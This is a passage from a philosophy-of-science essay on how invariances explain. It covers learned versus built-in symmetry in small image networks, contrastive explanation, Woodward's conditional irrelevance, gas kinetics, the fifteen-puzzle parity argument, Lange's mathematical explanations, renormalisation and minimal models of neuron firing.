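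On rotated images, the augmented networks were almost as accurate as the networks with shared weights, but their raw scores changed a great deal and their decisions depended on different pixels. A large change in scores need not change the answer. With only one rival digit, a lead of 10 points already gives a probability of more than 99.99%, so raising the lead to 20 makes almost no difference. The low saliency figure is suggestive but depends on how one draws the maps. Moskalev and colleagues kept only pixels with at least 90% of the strongest influence and then blurred the result, so a small change in the ranking of pixels could greatly reduce the similarity. They also adjusted the penalty until the similarity reached at least 0.95, so the figures of 0.95 are not findings.

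They then gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing, which the networks had not been trained on. The invariance of the augmented networks fell quickly, even with only a little clothing in the mix. Networks with shared weights and networks trained with the penalty remained invariant.

The penalty lowered accuracy on turned digits by about six percentage points. The penalised networks had become less sensitive to every change in the image, which made them somewhat more like the box that always shows 0. Moskalev and colleagues support this with a proof for a single-layer linear network, but it shows only that the penalty cannot increase the network's greatest sensitivity. The evidence that the penalty reduces sensitivity comes from their experiments.

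Later theoretical work is more favourable to learned invariance. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) studies networks whose layers only multiply and add, trained to minimise squared error. In these networks, shared constraints and data augmentation have the same best solutions, although a penalty adds points where training could stall. According to the paper, this does not hold generally for more complicated networks or other measures of error, but its experiments suggest that non-linear networks may still learn invariance from augmentation if they have enough data.

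This is compatible with the 2023 results, which came from non-linear networks with 10,000 training images and a different measure of error. The equivalence also concerns the function from input to output. The trained pair of units and the pair with shared weights can both compute x + y exactly, but only the pair with shared weights has symmetric parts. Moskalev and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to other kinds of network, so we can't infer from their small networks' poor performance on clothing how well a large image classifier trained on far more varied pictures would perform.

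### Testing the symmetry elsewhere

An investigator who can't open a box can still test the same symmetry on inputs outside its usual range. Suppose each of the two units can produce at most 10. While both inputs are below 9, neither unit reaches the limit and the display always shows x + y. For inputs of 12 and 4, the units give 9.2 and 6.8, which add up to 16. With the inputs swapped, they would give 5.2 and 10.8 without the limit, but the second unit stops at 10, so the display shows 15.2. A mirror-image pair with the same limit would pass this test at any inputs, because swapping the inputs only swaps the two units' outputs.

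By Curie's principle, a wholly symmetric mechanism would behave symmetrically on every input, so one reliable failure on an unfamiliar input rules out such a mechanism. A pass is weaker evidence that the mechanism is symmetric, since the penalised networks remained invariant on pictures of clothing although they had no shared weights. But a pass on unfamiliar inputs can still favour built-in over learned invariance, which a pass on ordinary inputs cannot. If built-in invariance always passes and only one in five learned invariances would, a pass multiplies the odds of built-in over learned invariance by five.

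Removing parts gives different information, but the results need careful comparison. Without its second unit, the box in the example treats its two inputs differently. So does the pair 0.7x + 0.2y and 0.2x + 0.7y after losing either unit, even though the two units mirror each other. A loss of symmetry after one removal therefore shows only that the remaining unit does not treat the inputs alike.

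The investigator should remove each unit in turn and compare the results. With inputs of 10 and 0 in both orders, the mirror-image pair gives 7 and 2 after one removal, and 2 and 7 after the other. The asymmetric pair gives 7 and 2, then 3 and 8. The asymmetric pair's second readings don't reverse its first, so its units can't be mirror images, even though the complete box passed every swap test within its normal range.

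## How the explanandum decides which transformations count

In every test so far, someone chose a transformation, such as swapping two dials, turning a picture or changing a dose, and then found out what stayed the same. In 1872 the German mathematician Felix Klein likewise proposed defining a geometry by first choosing which transformations it permits. The geometry is then the study of whatever those transformations leave unchanged. His approach became known as the Erlangen programme.

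Take a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 centimetres and an area of 6 square centimetres.

| Permitted transformations | An example | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, turning and reflecting | The sides are still 3, 4 and 5 | Lengths, angles, areas |
| Also enlarging and shrinking | Doubling gives 6, 8 and 10, with an area of 24 | Angles, ratios of lengths |
| Also stretching in one direction | Doubling only the 3 gives 6, 4 and about 7.2, with an area of 12 | Parallel lines, midpoints, ratios of areas |
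| Also viewing in perspective | Parallel edges may now meet, like rails in a photograph | Straightness of lines |

Each row adds transformations to those in the row above, so fewer properties remain unchanged. Rotation preserves length, for example, but stretching does not. Which transformations to permit depends on the purpose. A carpenter checking whether a shelf will fit can turn it but not stretch it, while a printer checking an enlarged drawing for distortion cares only about the ratios between lengths.

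### What counts as the same outcome

Someone who asks why an event happened makes a similar choice. She has to decide which small differences in how it happened would have made it a different outcome.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and identifies the question by three things:

- The topic, Pₖ, is the proposition to be explained.
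- The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic.
- The relevance relation, R, settles what sort of reason the questioner wants.

A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true only if Pₖ and A are true, the other members of X are false, and A bears the relation R to Pₖ and X. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than the pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. With a different X, the question may be why he ate it rather than refusing it, and the answer would give his motives. Changing R also changes the question. "Why does the blood circulate?" can be a request for a cause (the heart pumps it) or for a function (to carry oxygen to the tissues).

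The alternatives can also involve two systems. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* discusses the question of why Smith got paresis, a late effect of syphilis, when Jones did not. One generalisation linking paresis to syphilis explains both cases, and the questioner wants to know what made their outcomes differ.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen places no restriction on the relation R. As *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993) reports their argument, whether an answer is relevant then depends only on which relation someone has picked. Van Fraassen allows this. He says that even a witch's spell could count as relevant to why a conductor is warped, because we judge the answer later, when we ask how probable it is, how well it favours the topic over its rivals, and whether a better answer makes it irrelevant. The objection is serious for a theory of good explanation,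 but it does not affect the contrast class, which is the part that matters for invariants.

According to *Contrast explanation in economics* (Morgan and Patomäki, 2017), Alan Garfinkel introduced contrastive questions at about the same time, with problems of social theory in mind. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), he adds that the questioner must say which outcomes differ only inessentially. Suppose a fox eats a rabbit in a wood full of foxes. If we want to know why the rabbit got eaten at all, it is inessential which fox ate it or when. The path of that fox is then a poor answer, because if the rabbit had escaped it, another fox would probably have caught the rabbit's trail. The large number of foxes is a better answer.

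Garfinkel treats "differs inessentially from" as an equivalence relation. This means that every outcome is equivalent to itself, the order doesn't matter, and if o ~ o′ and o′ ~ o″ then o ~ o″, where o ~ o′ means that o differs inessentially from o′. These conditions sort the outcomes into groups that don't overlap. Everyday judgements often violate the third condition. A pressure of 2.00 atmospheres differs inessentially from 2.01, and 2.01 from 2.02, but enough such steps lead to 3, which differs essentially from 2.00. A scientist can avoid the problem by fixing a band beforehand, such as by counting anything between 1.95 and 2.05 as "doubled".

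Van Fraassen's contrast class can leave out some outcomes, whereas Garfinkel's equivalence relation must assign every outcome to a group. If the alternatives are that Adam ate the apple and that he ate the pear, the contrast class doesn't include his eating nothing. The two accounts are otherwise more similar than they seem, because van Fraassen's topic also groups outcomes. "The rabbit was eaten," for example, is true whichever fox ate it. Garfinkel makes this grouping explicit, so that people can argue about it.

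### When further detail makes no difference

Sorting the outcomes doesn't settle which details of the system a scientist can ignore. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, offers a condition for that, which he calls conditional irrelevance. Let E be the explanandum, let the Xs be a few higher-level variables such as temperature and volume, and let the Ys be a much larger number of detailed ones, such as the position and velocity of every molecule. The Ys are irrelevant to E conditional on the Xs if

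1. some interventions on the Xs change E,
2. some interventions on the Ys change E, and
3. once the Xs have particular values, no intervention on the Ys that is consistent with those values changes E.

The detail does matter by itself, since moving enough molecules will change the temperature, but it influences E only through the Xs. The condition is relative to E, so the same detail may be relevant to another explanandum. It is also stricter than multiple realisability, the idea that different arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. Multiple realisability requires only that some differences in detail leave the higher-level variable unchanged, while conditional irrelevance requires that every such difference also leave E unchanged.

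Van Fraassen uses a related idea about probabilities to compare answers. At one university, each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women had a lower admission rate overall because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. Suppose Janet applied to the history department and was turned down. Once we know which department she chose, learning that she is a woman doesn't change the probability of that result, so her choice of department "screens off" her sex. Woodward uses interventions instead of probabilities, because he wants to know what would happen if someone changed the details.

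The difference between Woodward's condition and the other two is easier to see in symbols. Let e(s) be the outcome that a detailed state s produces, and x(s) the values of the higher-level variables in that state. Whoever asks the question supplies the relation ~. The third part of Woodward's condition then requires that

if x(s) = x(s′), then e(s) ~ e(s′).

We choose ~ when we decide what to ask. We can also propose any x, but whether it passes this test depends on the system.

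### One gas, three questions

A cylinder 10 centimetres long is filled with air at room temperature and closed by a piston. Three questions about this gas lead to three sets of permitted changes.

**Why did the pressure double?** Someone has pushed the piston halfway in and let the gas return to its original temperature. A molecule of mass m that moves towards the piston at speed v bounces back, which changes its momentum by 2mv. If the cylinder has length L, the molecule returns after a time 2L/v, so it exerts an average force of mv²/L. Dividing by the area of the piston and adding up all N molecules gives the pressure

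P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V,

where V is the volume and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over all the molecules. Halving V doubles P because each molecule now hits the piston twice as often and just as hard. (Doubling the absolute temperature would also double the pressure, but the molecules would then hit about 1.4 times as often and 1.4 times as hard.)

The formula contains nothing about where any molecule is or which molecule has which speed. We could exchange the velocities of any two molecules, or move them all around the cylinder, and the explanation would be the same. There are a few exceptions, such as a gas whose molecules all move parallel to the piston, which could have the same energy but exert no pressure on it. Woodward therefore says that the detail is irrelevant for "almost all" states, meaning all except a set of measure zero. That is slightly too strong for a finite gas. Exchanging velocities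 leaves ⟨v²⟩ unchanged, but giving the molecules new random directions at the same speeds almost always changes it slightly, and the pressure with it. With 100 molecules, the typical change would be more than 10%. With the 10²¹ or so molecules in the cylinder, it is a few parts in a hundred billion, well inside any band an experimenter would choose.

**Why did this molecule strike the piston at this moment?** If the molecule was 50 nanometres away, moving towards the piston at 500 metres per second with nothing in between, it struck a tenth of a nanosecond later. Moving it sideways or rearranging the gas at the far end of the cylinder would not have changed the time.

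But the set of harmless changes shrinks quickly as we look further back in time. A molecule in ordinary air travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, nearly 200 times its diameter, so a tiny change in how two molecules meet grows at least a hundredfold by the next collision. After twelve collisions, or about two billionths of a second, a change of a trillion-trillionth of a diameter could determine whether the molecule hits or misses its next neighbour. This means that no short list of variables makes the rest of the detail irrelevant.

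Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who say that science would be in "model chaos" if every question were of this kind, and that anyone modelling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks.

The difficulty disappears if we change the wording slightly and ask, "Why did some molecule strike the piston at this moment?" About 3 × 10¹⁵ molecules strike it every nanosecond (if its area is 10 square centimetres), so the answer is easy and doesn't depend on any one molecule's path, as in the earlier example of the rabbit in a wood full of foxes.

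**Why did the gas reach equilibrium in this time?** This explanandum needs more precision, since pressure differences die out within milliseconds and temperature differences take far longer. Suppose that the cylinder stands upright with its original length and that the top starts out slightly warmer than the bottom, so that the air doesn't circulate. The temperature difference then shrinks to about 37% of its size in a time

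t ≈ L²/(π²α),

where α, the thermal diffusivity, measures how fast the gas evens out its temperature. For air, α is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second, so t is about 50 seconds.

We can still shuffle molecules within a thin horizontal layer, as long as its temperature and density stay the same, but no longer throughout the cylinder. Mixing fast molecules from the top with slow ones from the bottom would preserve the total energy, and hence the final pressure, but it would remove the temperature difference whose disappearance we want to explain.

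The size of the molecules matters here too, although the pressure formula leaves it out. If they were twice as wide but no heavier, they would travel a quarter as far between collisions, and the 50 seconds would become 200. *Autonomy generalised*, which develops Woodward's idea, calls this sort of case partial autonomy, where some lower-level details matter and others don't.

This has exceptions too. If someone could reverse every molecule's velocity halfway through, the molecules would retrace their paths and the temperature difference would grow again, even though the reversal left each layer's temperature unchanged. Such states are extraordinarily rare, and the slightest disturbance would destroy them.

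| Explanandum | Changes that preserve the answer | A change that alters it | Mechanism sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pressure doubled | Almost any that keep the number of molecules, volume and energy | Letting some gas escape | Impacts on the piston |
| This molecule struck at this moment | Changes too far away to affect it in time | A tiny shift a few collisions earlier | One particular chain of collisions |
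| The temperature evened out in this time | Almost any within a thin layer that keep its temperature and density | Mixing the layers beforehand | Transfer of energy from layer to layer |

### Choosing the transformations and discovering an invariant

Investigators choose which transformations to consider, but they don't choose what those transformations leave unchanged, so invariance is more than a convention. A chemist and a molecule-tracker can ask different questions without either being wrong. Klein could decide to study stretching, but not whether it preserves midpoints. Similarly, an experimenter who asks about pressure can't decide whether exchanging velocities affects it. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff think we are lucky that so many questions about large objects have answers that don't depend on small details. Calling this lucky would make no sense if we had chosen the answers ourselves.

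A more awkward objection is that we seem to pick exactly those changes that preserve the explanandum. Let G be the set of all changes that keep the pressure within the chosen band. The pressure is then invariant under G by definition, so this invariance teaches us nothing about gases.

This is right about G. But an investigator can discover that some other set of changes, H, lies inside G, provided she can describe H without mentioning the outcome, as "exchange the velocities of any two molecules" does. Such exchanges might have altered the pressure, as they do alter when a given molecule strikes the piston. She can also discover that a few variables are enough to determine the pressure, so that three numbers (the amount of gas, its volume and its temperature) can replace 10²² or so positions and velocities. Both findings could have been false, whereas the invariance of pressure under G could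 not.

Fixing H before collecting the data is safest. People sometimes notice an invariance first and describe the transformations afterwards, which is fine if they then test it on new cases. The danger is trimming H each time an exchange fails, until it contains only the exchanges that worked.

If we allowed every transformation, no one could suspect us of picking convenient ones, but almost nothing would be invariant. If geometers permitted every one-to-one rearrangement of the points in a plane, a square could become a triangle or even a line, because all three have the same infinite number of points. If we could give the gas molecules any velocities and pile them in one corner, only their number and kind would stay the same. When researchers match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm, permitting every possible mapping causes the opposite problem, because almost any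 algorithm will then fit. The question we are trying to answer should set the limits. Someone who asks why pushing in the piston doubled the pressure already assumes that no gas escaped and that the temperature ended where it began.

People can still disagree about how far the permitted changes should extend. The philosopher Brad Weslake argues that explanations using the ideal gas law are better because the law would hold even if molecules obeyed Newtonian rather than quantum mechanics. Woodward replies that the law would also hold if little men pushed the molecules about in the right way, and that this adds nothing to its power to explain real gases. He thinks the Newtonian model is useful because it shares with the actual quantum laws some general features that are enough to produce the gas law. His view seems better. Imagining different laws is a good way to find out which features of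 the laws matter, but the explanation depends on the actual laws having those features.

### Franklin-Hall's complaint about grain

Someone who has settled on an explanandum still has to decide how finely to divide the system. Franklin-Hall complains that philosophers who favour mechanisms have no principle for doing this. She considers why a nerve cell releases neurotransmitter at one end when exposed to neurotransmitter at the other. The textbook answer describes receptors that open, sodium that rushes in, a wave of further channels opening along the cell and calcium that triggers the release. She then constructs three rivals, each of which describes organised parts and leads correctly from input to output:

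- The membrane vibrates slightly whenever neurotransmitter binds to it, and release follows the vibration, which has no effect on it.
- The cell consists of four large chunks from end to end, and each chunk changes the state of the next.
- Every atom in the cell moves according to the laws of physics.

No textbook would include any of these, and Franklin-Hall asks what rules them out. The vibration fails Woodward's test for causes, because preventing it would not prevent the release. She thinks mechanists can reasonably borrow that test, but points out that they then deserve little credit for ruling the vibration out.

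The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. The mechanist Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if intervening on the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and intervening on the whole can change the behaviour of the part. A quarter-neuron passes this test, because damaging it can stop the release and stimulating the cell changes the quarter-neuron's state. Requiring parts to have stable properties doesn't help either. Quarter-neurons have properties as stable as the cell's overall behaviour, and if we required the greatest possible stability, only the basic particles of physics would qualify.

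Many mechanists would exclude the atoms by saying that an explanation should describe only the parts one level down. Franklin-Hall replies that this presupposes an account of what a part is. She also asks why an explanation should stop there. If describing a system's parts improves the explanation, describing the parts of those parts should improve it again, and so on down to the atoms.

Conditional irrelevance is the best answer to when to stop. Opening the cell reveals things that affect the release, such as whether the sodium channels can open. Once the states of the channels and the other large molecules are given, almost all further differences among the atoms have no effect on whether the release occurs, so we can stop there for this explanandum. If we had stopped earlier, we could not say what happens when the channels fail.

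Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's standards don't favour this level. Woodward rates explanations by how many questions they answer about what would have happened if things had been different, and she thinks a complete physical account would always answer more. Adding a requirement that the cited cause cover every way of producing the effect makes the standards favour explanations so general that they are nearly empty. Her example is a pigeon that pecks at red targets but also pecks when someone tickles its chin or stimulates its brain. Under the added requirement, the cause to cite seems to be "red target or tickling or stimulation".

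Woodward replies to the second point that these are separate variables, which an experimenter can change independently. A blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling, and lumping the causes together hides this. He replies to the first point that adding detail answers no further questions about the explanandum if the explanandum doesn't depend on that detail. He also counts only explanations that someone has actually produced. In the 1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred, although he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved. An answer that followed from that theory only in principle didn't explain superconductivity to him.

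Woodward claims only that the coarser explanation is no worse than the finer one, which will disappoint anyone who thinks the textbook account would be better even for a being that could track every atom. He doubts that we should give much weight to our intuitions about such a being. He also doesn't expect one level of explanation always to be enough. Facts about the brain probably matter to many psychological phenomena even when the psychological variables are given, and the best explanation would then include both.

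These points don't rule out dividing the neuron into quarters. Given whether each chunk passes on the signal, the channels inside it make no further difference to the release, so the four-chunk model satisfies conditional irrelevance as well as the textbook model does. It does worse when the explanandum is wider. Pufferfish poison blocks sodium channels along the whole cell, and a model that mentions only chunks can't explain why this stops the signal. But doctors examining an injured nerve do divide it by length, because they want to know where the signal fails.

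Lengths of nerve are good parts for some questions and poor ones for others. Franklin-Hall could object that this only moves the problem from choosing parts to choosing questions. It does, but she herself holds that a mechanism is well defined only relative to some behaviour that we have to pick out. A mechanist who knows which differences in outcome matter, and which interventions the explanation must cover, can give reasons for preferring channels to lengths of nerve. Without that information, there may be no fact about which division is correct.

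## Whether an invariant can explain without a mechanism

The textbook explanations of the gas and the nerve cell both describe what parts do, for example that molecules hit a piston or that channels open in a membrane. Some questions seem to have complete answers that don't describe what any parts do.

The fifteen puzzle is a four-by-four frame that holds 15 numbered tiles and leaves one gap. A player can slide a tile into the gap from above, below or either side. In the solved arrangement, the numbers run in order from the top left, with the gap at the bottom right. The American puzzle-maker Sam Loyd offered $1,000 to anyone who could swap tiles 14 and 15 and leave everything else in its solved position, but no sequence of slides can do this.

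### The parity of the fifteen puzzle

If we count the gap as tile 16 and read the frame row by row, each arrangement is an ordering of 16 numbers. We call an ordering even or odd according to whether the number of pairs with the larger number first is even or odd. Exchanging two adjacent numbers in the ordering changes this count by one. Exchanging two numbers with k others between them takes 2k + 1 such steps, which is an odd number. So exchanging any two numbers turns an even ordering into an odd one, or the reverse.

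Let p be 0 for an even ordering and 1 for an odd one. Let d be the number of rows plus the number of columns between the gap and the bottom right corner. Every slide swaps the gap (tile 16) with a neighboring tile, which switches p and changes d by 1. Whether p + d is even or odd therefore never changes.

In the solved arrangement, p + d = 0. With only 14 and 15 exchanged, the gap is still in the corner but the ordering is odd, so p + d = 1. No sequence of slides leads from one arrangement to the other.

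Swapping 14 and 15 pairs each arrangement where p + d is even with one where it is odd, so exactly half of the 16! arrangements, or about 10.5 trillion, have the same parity as the solved one. The invariant shows only that a player cannot reach the other half. In 1879 the mathematicians William Woolsey Johnson and William Story also proved that a player can reach every arrangement with the right parity.

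The explanation is the same whether fingers, a motor or a computer program moves the tiles. A full record of a million failed attempts would show how each one went, but it wouldn't explain why the next attempt must fail.

But the explanation does depend on the frame. Suppose somebody cuts a channel that lets a tile slide diagonally between the space where 14 belongs and the space above 15. Seven slides now win the prize: 12 down, 11 right, 15 up, 14 right, 15 diagonally down and left, 11 left and 12 up. The diagonal slide changes p but not d, so parity no longer rules out a solution.

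### Explanation by constraint

Philosophers call this kind of explanation an explanation by constraint. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, gives the best-known defence of the idea. One of his examples is a mother who fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. Another is a person who can't untie a trefoil knot, a closed loop that nobody can untangle without cutting it. Applied to Loyd's problem, his argument runs as follows:

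1. The mathematical fact about parity is more necessary than any causal law. It would still be true if the forces of nature were different.
2. The frame and the permitted slides could have been different, but they are part of what the question is about. Anyone who asks why nobody has won the prize takes them for granted.
3. Together these facts make failure inevitable, and more strongly so than any causes could make it.
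4. The explanation works by showing this stronger necessity and not by describing causes, so it is not a causal explanation.

Lange does not define such explanations by the absence of causes, because an ordinary causal explanation may cite none, as when a physicist says that a body moves steadily because no force acts on it. An explanation can also need mathematics without being of this kind. Physicists use an integral to explain the strength of the electric field near a long charged wire, but the explanation still depends on what charges do. The stronger facts don't all have to be mathematical. Lange includes Newton's second law because it belongs to the framework within which any force would have to act.

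Lange is less sure about an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. If someone throws a bundle of sticks into the air, more of them will be nearly horizontal than nearly vertical at any moment, because there are more ways to be nearly horizontal. Half of all directions lie within 30° of the horizontal, and only about 13% within 30° of the vertical. But Lange points out that sticks all spinning steadily about horizontal axes would be vertical as often as horizontal. The explanation therefore seems to rely on how people throw sticks as well as on geometry.

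### Explanations that run backwards

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's account allows explanations that run in the wrong direction. They model their objection on an old puzzle about a flagpole. When the sun is 45° above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, but the shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height, even though we can use the same trigonometry to calculate either from the other.

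The inference in Lange's examples also works in reverse. If a mother has shared her strawberries equally among three children, she can't have had 23. If a customer solves a fifteen puzzle straight from the box, the factory can't have packed it with only 14 and 15 swapped. Her success is evidence of how the factory packed the tiles, but it doesn't explain why the factory packed them that way. The mathematics is the same in both directions, so Craver and Povich conclude that something else about the world must determine which fact explains the other.

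According to *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020), Lange has replied that in the genuine cases, unlike the reversed ones, people understand the empirical fact to be part of the arrangement they are asking about. Craver and Povich had considered this sort of defence, and they answer that the reversed question can include the empirical fact too. One can ask why 14 and 15 weren't exchanged in the puzzle that the customer solved. Her solving it is then part of the question, just as the frame was in Loyd's problem.

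This objection seems to refute the claim that these explanations work by necessity alone. The diagonal channel suggests where the direction of explanation comes from. Cutting the channel changes which arrangements players can reach, but moving the tiles doesn't change the frame. Lange's central observation still holds, though, because once we take the frame for granted, no further fact about causes helps explain why everybody fails.

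A second worry is that Lange's method could make almost any causal explanation look mathematical. For example, if we include the straight path of light, the height of a pole and the angle of the sun in the question, the length of the pole's shadow follows by trigonometry. Craver and Povich conclude only that every mechanism has to work within mathematical limits, and that a full explanation may need to cite both. Andersen, in *Complements, Not Competitors*, likewise argues that stating more precisely what is to be explained reveals causal and mathematical explanations that support each other.

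### An exponent shared by fluids and magnets

The fifteen puzzle is an example of explaining why something can't happen. Other explanations that seem not to use mechanisms are about patterns that appear in very different materials.

If someone heats water in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour above it denser. The difference between them disappears at a critical temperature T_c of about 374°C. Just below that temperature the difference in density is proportional to

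(T_c − T)^β,

with β about 0.33. Xenon reaches its critical point at about 17°C, but its β is the same. A magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature too, and if its atoms can point in only two opposite directions, β is again about 0.33. (If they can point in any direction, it is about 0.37.) The van der Waals equation, which improves on the ideal gas law elsewhere, wrongly predicts 0.5.

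Physicists call this agreement universality, and they group systems with the same exponents into a universality class. They explain the agreement by renormalisation, a method of removing detail step by step. The simplest version uses a model magnet, a lattice of atoms that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours.

1. Divide the lattice into blocks two atoms wide, and replace each block with a single "atom" pointing the way most of its members do. Settle ties at random.
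2. Shrink the new lattice until its atoms are as close together as the old ones were.
3. Work out which forces between the new atoms would produce the same large-scale behaviour.
4. Treat the result as a new magnet and repeat.

Each round turns one possible system into another. A system that a round leaves unchanged is a fixed point. Materials at their critical temperatures belong to the same universality class if repeated rounds take them to the same fixed point. A fluid can belong to the same class as the magnets because one can treat it as a lattice of cells that are each full or empty, just as each spin in the magnets is up or down.

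Near the fixed point one can calculate what happens to each difference between two materials. In three dimensions, the slowest-fading of the details that don't matter shrinks to about 56% of its size in each round, so ten rounds leave about 0.3% of it. The distance from the critical temperature, t, roughly triples instead. Let ξ be the distance over which atoms tend to agree with one another. Each round halves all distances, so

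ξ(t) = 2ξ(3t).

A power law, ξ proportional to t^(−ν), satisfies this equation if 3^ν = 2, so ν is about 0.63. This exponent depends only on how fast t grows near the fixed point, so every material that reaches the same fixed point must have the same exponent. The value of 0.33 follows similarly from this growth rate and the growth rate of an applied magnetic field.

### Batterman and Rice on minimal models

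A minimal model deliberately leaves out nearly everything about real systems except what their shared behaviour requires. Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that such a model explains because of an account of why the details that distinguish those systems are irrelevant, not because it has features in common with them.

Batterman and Rice's main example is a model fluid made of particles that hop around a hexagonal grid in six directions. When particles collide head-on, they turn through 60°. No real fluid works like this, but averaged over thousands of particles, the model flows through a pipe as water does, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Batterman and Rice hold that renormalisation identifies three features the model shares with real fluids: particles affect only their neighbours, their number and total momentum stay constant, and no direction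 is special. They add that a satisfactory account must explain why these features are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant and why such different fluids share the features.

Lange raised three objections in 2015, and *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* answers each of them. The first is another objection about direction. If the grid explains the flow of water because both belong to one universality class, then water should equally explain the grid, and no physicist thinks it does. The paper replies that neither explains the other, because what needs explaining is why so many different systems behave alike. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, also says that critics have mistaken what is being explained, which is the stability of the behaviour when the details change. This is a good answer, but it means that the crude model no longer explains how water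 flows. The model is just one more member of the class, useful because it is easy to calculate with.

Lange also objects that reaching the same fixed point is a common feature, and that Batterman and Rice therefore still rely on the common-features approach. Their defender accepts that it may be, but says that citing it explains nothing without an account of how renormalisation removes the irrelevant details. The two sides now seem to differ mainly over what to call the explanation.

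The remaining objection is that Batterman and Rice ask for too much, because a physicist who explains a fluid's behaviour by its symmetry doesn't also have to explain why the fluid is symmetrical. The reply is that without this second explanation, the resemblance between the grid and water might be a coincidence. That possibility is a reason to do the calculation before trusting the grid, but it doesn't show that the explanation by symmetry was incomplete.

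### Showing that details are irrelevant and showing why

Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues that renormalisation shows that the details are irrelevant, but not why they are. If the only answer is that the behaviour stays the same whatever the details are, we have learned nothing new. He also thinks we don't need to know why. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are nearly round, and we can explain this without investigating why their colour makes no difference.

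His first point is too strong for the critical exponents. The calculation gives the rate at which each difference fades as one averages over larger blocks, so it shows more than that the difference has no effect. Povich himself grants that the line between "that" and "why" is blurred for the model fluid. He is more convincing about the features that remain. Renormalisation doesn't explain why water has no preferred direction while liquid crystals do. To explain that, we need to know that many liquid crystals consist of rod-shaped molecules, which tend to line up.

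Rolling also shows that an ordinary mechanical explanation can account for irrelevance. A uniform solid ball rolls down a slope of angle φ with acceleration

a = (5/7)g sin φ.

The ball's mass and radius cancel out in the derivation. Working through the forces therefore shows why a heavy ball rolls no faster than a light one, without a separate theory of why mass and radius are irrelevant.

Povich himself thinks that minimal models explain by correctly representing what the behaviour depends on, whether or not the dependence is causal. Batterman and Rice's other example, Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have equal numbers of males and females, fits this view. When one sex is rarer, its members have better mating prospects, so parents inclined to produce that sex have more grandchildren. The numbers balance if sons and daughters take equal resources to raise. Povich imagines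 raising the metabolism of all the males in a population for many generations, which would increase the resources needed to raise sons and shift the ratio. The resources needed are then a cause in Woodward's sense. Povich doubts that conservation of momentum is also a cause in this sense, since it is hard to imagine intervening on a law of nature.

### Neurons with different channels

In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2015) applies Batterman's approach to nerve cells. In 1948 Alan Hodgkin passed electric currents into single neurons from crabs and sorted them by their response. Class I neurons begin firing very slowly when the current is just strong enough, and speed up smoothly as it increases. Class II neurons start at a higher rate, which changes little as the current increases. Class III neurons don't keep firing.

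Class I behaviour also occurs in rat neurons and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex, although their membranes differ greatly. Biologists know of more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel. Ross asks why such different cells share the same firing pattern.

The answer begins with a detailed model of each neuron. Some of its variables change much faster than others, so mathematicians can replace the fast ones with the values that they quickly approach. This leaves two variables, one for excitation and one for recovery. In class I neurons, a rising current brings the resting state and the threshold for firing together until both disappear, and the cell then fires repeatedly. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that every model with this kind of transition reduces to

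dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r.

Here θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle, pictured as a point on a circle, and r measures how far the input is above the threshold. If we substitute x = tan(θ/2), the equation becomes dx/dt = x² + r. When r is negative, x can rest at −√(−r), and the neuron fires if x is pushed past +√(−r). When r is positive, there is no resting state, and one trip around the circle takes π/√r. The firing rate is therefore √r/π, which rises smoothly from zero, as it does in class I neurons. The equation holds near the point where firing begins.

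Ross accepts that the equation alone might only describe this behaviour. She thinks the explanation also needs the proof that all the detailed models reduce to that equation.

### Whether the model must map onto parts

Ross argues against a requirement that David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed in 2011 for explanatory models in neuroscience. The variables in the model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between variables must correspond to causal relations between parts. Kaplan and Craver also hold that a model explains better the more relevant detail it includes. In their view, a model that fails the requirement may predict the behaviour without explaining it, as a barometer predicts the weather without explaining it. Craver calls models that only link inputs to outputs "complete black boxes".

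The reduced equation appears to fail, because r is an input and θ describes the state of the whole cell rather than any part of it. Adding detail would make the equation less useful for answering Ross's question, because a model that included one neuron's channels would no longer apply to other neurons.

Mechanists can reply that the equation still describes a mechanism, though very abstractly. Kaplan requires a model to have at least one variable that corresponds to a part and at least one relation that corresponds to a causal dependence. The two-variable model meets this standard because excitation and recovery stand for groups of channels that open and close at different speeds. Richard FitzHugh used these different speeds to simplify a model of the neuron in 1960, long before the theorem, so nobody chose this level of description to fit the result. The model leaves out detail, as Jacob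 and Monod's account of the repressor did.

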